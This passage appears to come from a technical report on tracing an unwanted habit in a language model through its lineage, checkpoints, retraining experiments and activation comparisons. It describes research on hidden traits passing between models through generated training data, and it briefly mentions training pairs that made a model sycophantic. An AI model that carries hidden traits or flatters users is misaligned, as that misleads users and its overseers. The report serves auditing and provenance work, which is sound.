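A backward search from P2 reaches D2 through P1, S, M and F2, so D2 could have contributed. The search is fast and doesn't require running any model. Failing to reach D2 would be more informative, because a complete record with no path from D2 to P2 would rule D2 out. The toy record can't rule anything out so firmly, because it contains no history for B, T or W. If W's developer had trained it on D2, D2 could have affected P2 by a second route that the record omits.

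To find out whether D2 contributed, the makers can start by testing models they already have. If F2 has the tic and B doesn't, the fine-tuning run on D2 brought it out in F2, although something else may have produced it in P2. If F2 doesn't have the tic, D2 may still have contributed, because a merged model can show a tic that neither parent has.

B may still be responsible for the tic even if it never shows it, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) suggests. The study measured cognitive biases, such as judging an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a negative score means that a model leans the opposite way from people. On one such measure, the base models OLMo-7B and T5-11B scored 0.04 and −0.03, close to no bias, while their instruction-tuned versions scored −0.32 and 0.50.

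To test whether the bias came from the fine-tuning data, Itzhak and colleagues trained each base model on each of the two instruction datasets, with three random seeds per combination. Most models built on OLMo still had negative scores and most built on T5 still had positive ones, regardless of the dataset. The direction of the bias therefore depended largely on the base model, although the base models themselves barely showed the bias.

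The models were also compared on 32 biases at once, grouped first by base model and then by dataset. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by dataset 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. The base model mattered more than the dataset, but the groups overlapped heavily. Fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

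P2's makers could copy this design with a second base model. Since F1 and F2 already exist, doing the experiment once would take only two more fine-tuning runs, one on D1 and one on D2. If the tic appears in the models built on B but not in the other two, B is the more likely source, even if B itself never showed the tic.

### Which other models should be retested?

If the makers do trace the tic to D2, they can use a forward search to list the models to check. Each model needs one behavioural test and no training, and a system like MGit can run a stored test on all of them. The number of positive results depends on how reliably traits pass from parent to child.

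According to *Inherited Weights* (2026), a fine-tuned model gets most of its knowledge from its pretrained ancestor, along with the ancestor's tokeniser, cultural defaults, opinions and licence obligations. It can also inherit things that are hard to see, such as memorised training text and weaknesses. Research cited in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* suggests that a weakness found in a base model is more likely to affect its fine-tuned children than one found in an unrelated model.

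The same paper measures inheritance directly. In 22 of 24 cases, the child model still predicted its parent's fine-tuning examples better than the original base model did. On new examples of the same tasks, it did so in only 11 of 24 cases, about what chance would give. Children inherited better prediction of particular training texts much more reliably than any general improvement at the task.

Small changes in training can decide whether a trait lasts. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) describes experiments that gave a model a trait and then repeatedly fine-tuned it on documents sampled from the previous round. With enough data, one trait lasted for at least 20 rounds without growing. Another trait grew stronger when 24 documents were used to instill it, but almost disappeared by the sixth round when 26 were used. A lineage graph would have the same shape in both cases.

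Traits can also pass through a long series of models via training data alone. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extended the subliminal learning experiment to a chain of ten students. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and had it write number sequences. Each student, a fresh copy of the original model, trained on the previous model's numbers and then wrote numbers for the next student. The fine-tuned model mentioned owls in every test answer, the first student in 55.6% of them and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model did not mention owls in any of 300 answers. Every student started from the original weights, so a search that follows only weights would link each one to Qwen2.5-7B and miss the chain of training data that passed on the preference. The rates may be unusually high, because Vo and colleagues chose two of their three chains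 partly for how much of the data survived the filter.

As in the single-step experiments, whether the trait appeared depended on the system prompt. Without Qwen's default prompt, the tenth students mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, but their internal activations had still shifted in the same direction as the owl-loving models' on all 20 test prompts. When Vo and colleagues added a tenth student's average shift to the original model's activations, that model began to mention owls, even without the system prompt. Failing to find the trait in a retest under one system prompt therefore doesn't prove that it is gone. It is unknown whether a student that never shows the trait can still pass it on.

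### At which checkpoint did the tic first appear?

For this question, the record supplies the saved checkpoints in order, and the makers have to test them. They don't need to test them all if the tic, once present, stays. Suppose pref2 saved 16 checkpoints, C1 to C16, and the makers know that C16 has the tic. They test C8 and don't find it, so it appeared later. C12 has it, C10 doesn't and C11 does, so C11 is the first checkpoint with the tic. Each test halves the number of candidates, so n checkpoints take about log₂(n) tests, or 4 for 16 checkpoints and 10 for 1,000.

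In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this method to find when Pythia language models could first complete a given pattern, and confirmed that the models did not later lose the ability. Each Pythia run has 154 saved checkpoints, and the search needs to test at most 8 of them. Late in training, the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so the search could not locate the change more precisely than that.

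The method can miss a tic's first appearance if the tic fades and returns. Suppose it was present from C3 to C5, vanished, and came back at C11. The makers would test C8, C12, C10 and C11 as before, get the same four results, and again arrive at C11. The tic does switch from absent to present there, but it first appeared at C3. To be sure of finding the first appearance, they would have to test every checkpoint from the beginning until they found the tic.

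*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes such reversals, in which runs passed 95% test accuracy and much later fell below it again. The experimenters therefore measured every run at intervals of 100 steps. During this scan they saved only a hash of the model's state and a few measurements, not checkpoints. Afterwards they retrained each run from its seed, saved the model at the steps they wanted, and checked it against the hash. If P2's makers have too few checkpoints, they could do the same with one more training run, as long as their software and hardware repeat a run exactly.

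A tic can also grow slowly, as the goblin habit in OpenAI's models did, and then someone has to choose a threshold rate to identify the first checkpoint that has it. Low rates are easy to miss. A model that shows the tic in 1% of its answers has a 5% chance of showing none in a sample of 300. One miss sends the search into the wrong half of the checkpoints, and over eight such tests the chance of at least one miss could reach a third.

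Knowing when a behaviour first appeared doesn't identify its cause. Baherwani and colleagues ran the same search on ten runs with different random seeds at each model size. The same ability appeared at widely different steps, and in some of the smaller models it never appeared. The examples that P2 processed just before C11 are worth inspecting, but earlier training may be mostly responsible for the behaviour.

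### Would the tic vanish without F1?

Once the makers have decided what, if anything, replaces F1, they can use the merging recipe to produce the altered M immediately and test it for the tic. Learning about P2 takes three training runs for each altered M, because they have to distil it on R and repeat both rounds of preference tuning with new rollouts.

If they do this once and the tic disappears, F1 may have been necessary, or the tic may appear in some runs and not others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, which describes fine-tuning models to reason in Greek, shows how large such variation can be. The researchers trained one recipe three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. That range was wider than any of the differences between recipes that they had spent weeks interpreting.

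They calculated how many seeds each version of an experiment needs. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, the number is about

n = 2 × (3.24 × σ / Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds, 4.4 points in their case. Their largest effect, 6.3 points, needed about 11 seeds per version, and one of 3.2 points needed about 40. They couldn't afford either. Three runs are also too few to measure σ well.

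For P2, suppose the tic's rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points. If removing F1 lowers the rate by 20 points, the formula gives two seeds per version, though the formula is probably too optimistic with so few seeds. If the drop is 5 points, it gives 21 seeds per version, or 63 training runs just for the version without F1.

Some traits vary more than others. The three Greek models had very different scores, but all of them reasoned almost entirely in Greek. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply. The larger ones slowly converged again, but the smaller ones never did. The models agreed more on common words and grammatical words than on rare words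 and content words. One retraining therefore shows least about habits such as a tic built on a rare noun, and the makers should measure how much the tic varies before they plan the experiment.

An estimate may be enough to decide which stage to retrain first. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) estimate how a model's behaviour would differ if the updates from one stage of training had not happened. Their method resembles the unrolled methods for single training examples, but covers whole stages. They compared the estimates with actual retraining on three-stage pipelines.

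| Task | Correlation, stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Online comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

Zhang and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error. The bound grows exponentially with the number of steps since the stage began, so the guarantee is weakest for early stages. The results for faces fit this pattern, but those for X-rays don't. The method was also worse at identifying corrupted examples when they were spread evenly over the run than when they were concentrated in a few batches.

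The estimates require the weights, optimiser state and settings to be saved throughout training, and few lineage records contain these. The estimates also don't cover merges, and for P2 they would leave out F1's effect on the rollouts.

### What share is due to each ancestor?

The makers might want to say that D1 is responsible for 30% of the tic and T for 70%. The approach that takes the least compute is to leave out one input at a time, which requires k altered versions of the pipeline for k inputs but doesn't show how the inputs act in combination. Testing every combination takes 2ᵏ versions, one of which already exists. Ten inputs therefore need 10 new versions under the first approach and 1,023 under the second.

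The lineage graph can reduce the training needed by showing which intermediate models several versions share. With D1, D2, R and W as the inputs, removing a fine-tuning dataset means using B in place of F1 or F2, removing R means skipping distillation, and removing W means stopping before preference tuning. Leaving out one input at a time takes 8 training runs with one seed. Testing all 15 new combinations takes 17 runs, because versions with and without W can use the same student.

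Even when every result is known, each dataset's share depends on the rule used to assign it. Suppose the tic appears in either 20% of answers or none, and only D1 and D2 matter. The tic may require both datasets, as the toy merge's habit required both parents, or either dataset may be enough. The table gives the percentage points that three rules assign to D1 and D2 in each case.

| Rule | Both needed | Either enough |
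|---|---|---|
| Remove each from the full set | 20 and 20 | 0 and 0 |
| Add D1 first, then D2 | 0 and 20 | 20 and 0 |
| Average over both orders | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |

Under the first rule, the shares add up to 40 points in one case and zero in the other, although the tic's rate is 20% in both. Under the second, the shares depend on an arbitrary order. Under the third, known in game theory as the Shapley value, the shares always add up to the right total. But they are the same in both cases, even though removing D1 would eliminate the tic in the first and have no effect in the second. The four measured rates are more useful for repairing P2 than any of these shares.

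Chockler and Halpern, whose work Zhang and colleagues cite, define responsibility in a way that does separate the two cases. Their definition gives a cause the value 1/(1 + m), where m is the smallest number of other changes needed before removing that cause makes a difference. D1 and D2 each get 1 if both are needed and ½ if either is enough. These values are not shares of a total, and finding m can again require testing many combinations.

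Training data often contains duplicate causes of the same behaviour. In experiments by Blank and colleagues, for example, a random fraction of the pairs that made a model sycophantic produced the full effect. Cheney illustrates the same difficulty with a program that divides by (x² − 1)·y. If x is 1 and y is 0, correcting either value alone still leaves a division by zero, so a user who changes one input at a time will never find the fault.

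B can't have a share at all until the makers decide what replaces it.

### What inside the model produces it?

A provenance record doesn't describe mechanisms. It can help investigators choose which models to compare, and comparisons between close relatives have been productive.

One method compares a fine-tuned model with its parent. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers ran both models on the same text and calculated the average difference between their activations. They then replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along this difference with the corresponding part from the parent. In all three models they tested, predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse, so the difference had helped the model predict that data. If the record named the wrong parent, the comparison would mix the effects of several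 training steps.

A second method compares the checkpoints on either side of a change, which a checkpoint search can locate. Baherwani and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model uses at each point. They took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint that had an ability and imposed them on the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the ability without any training. If the tic appeared abruptly at C11, P2's makers could try imposing C11's attention patterns on C10.

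*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a period in training when models did worse than chance on a task because they copied a repeated name. A mechanism that suppresses such copying was still weak then and became important later. Giving the early model the later model's suppression parameters moved its behaviour part of the way towards the later model's. Someone with only the final checkpoint would see the suppression but could easily miss how the earlier errors arose.

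These experiments need much less computing than retraining, but they require access to the weights and much skilled work. A positive result shows that a component can produce a behaviour, but not that the component is necessary for it, as Vo and colleagues note about their own experiment. The model may have other ways to produce the same behaviour.

### Records, experiments and strength of answer

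| Question | What the record must contain | What the makers must add | Strength of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could D2 have contributed? | Every path into P2, including the histories of B, T and W | Nothing | A firm no if there is no path, otherwise only a possibility |
| Which other models should be retested? | Forward links through data as well as weights | One behavioural test per model, under the relevant system prompts | A complete list of candidates, but a negative test doesn't prove that a trait is absent |
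| At which checkpoint did the tic first appear? | Checkpoints in order, or what is needed to regenerate them | About log₂(n) tests if the tic stays, up to n if it can fade | Accurate to the gap between checkpoints, for this run only |
| Would the tic vanish without F1? | Merging formula, R, W, code, settings and seeds | Three training runs for each replacement and seed | Good for large effects, weak for small ones |
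| What share is due to each ancestor? | The same for every input | k altered versions, or 2ᵏ − 1 for all combinations, and a rule for dividing | Measured effects can be sound, but the shares depend on the rule |
| What inside the model produces it? | The true parent, and checkpoints on either side of the change | Comparisons of activations and interventions on them | Can show that a component is sufficient, rarely that it is the only one |
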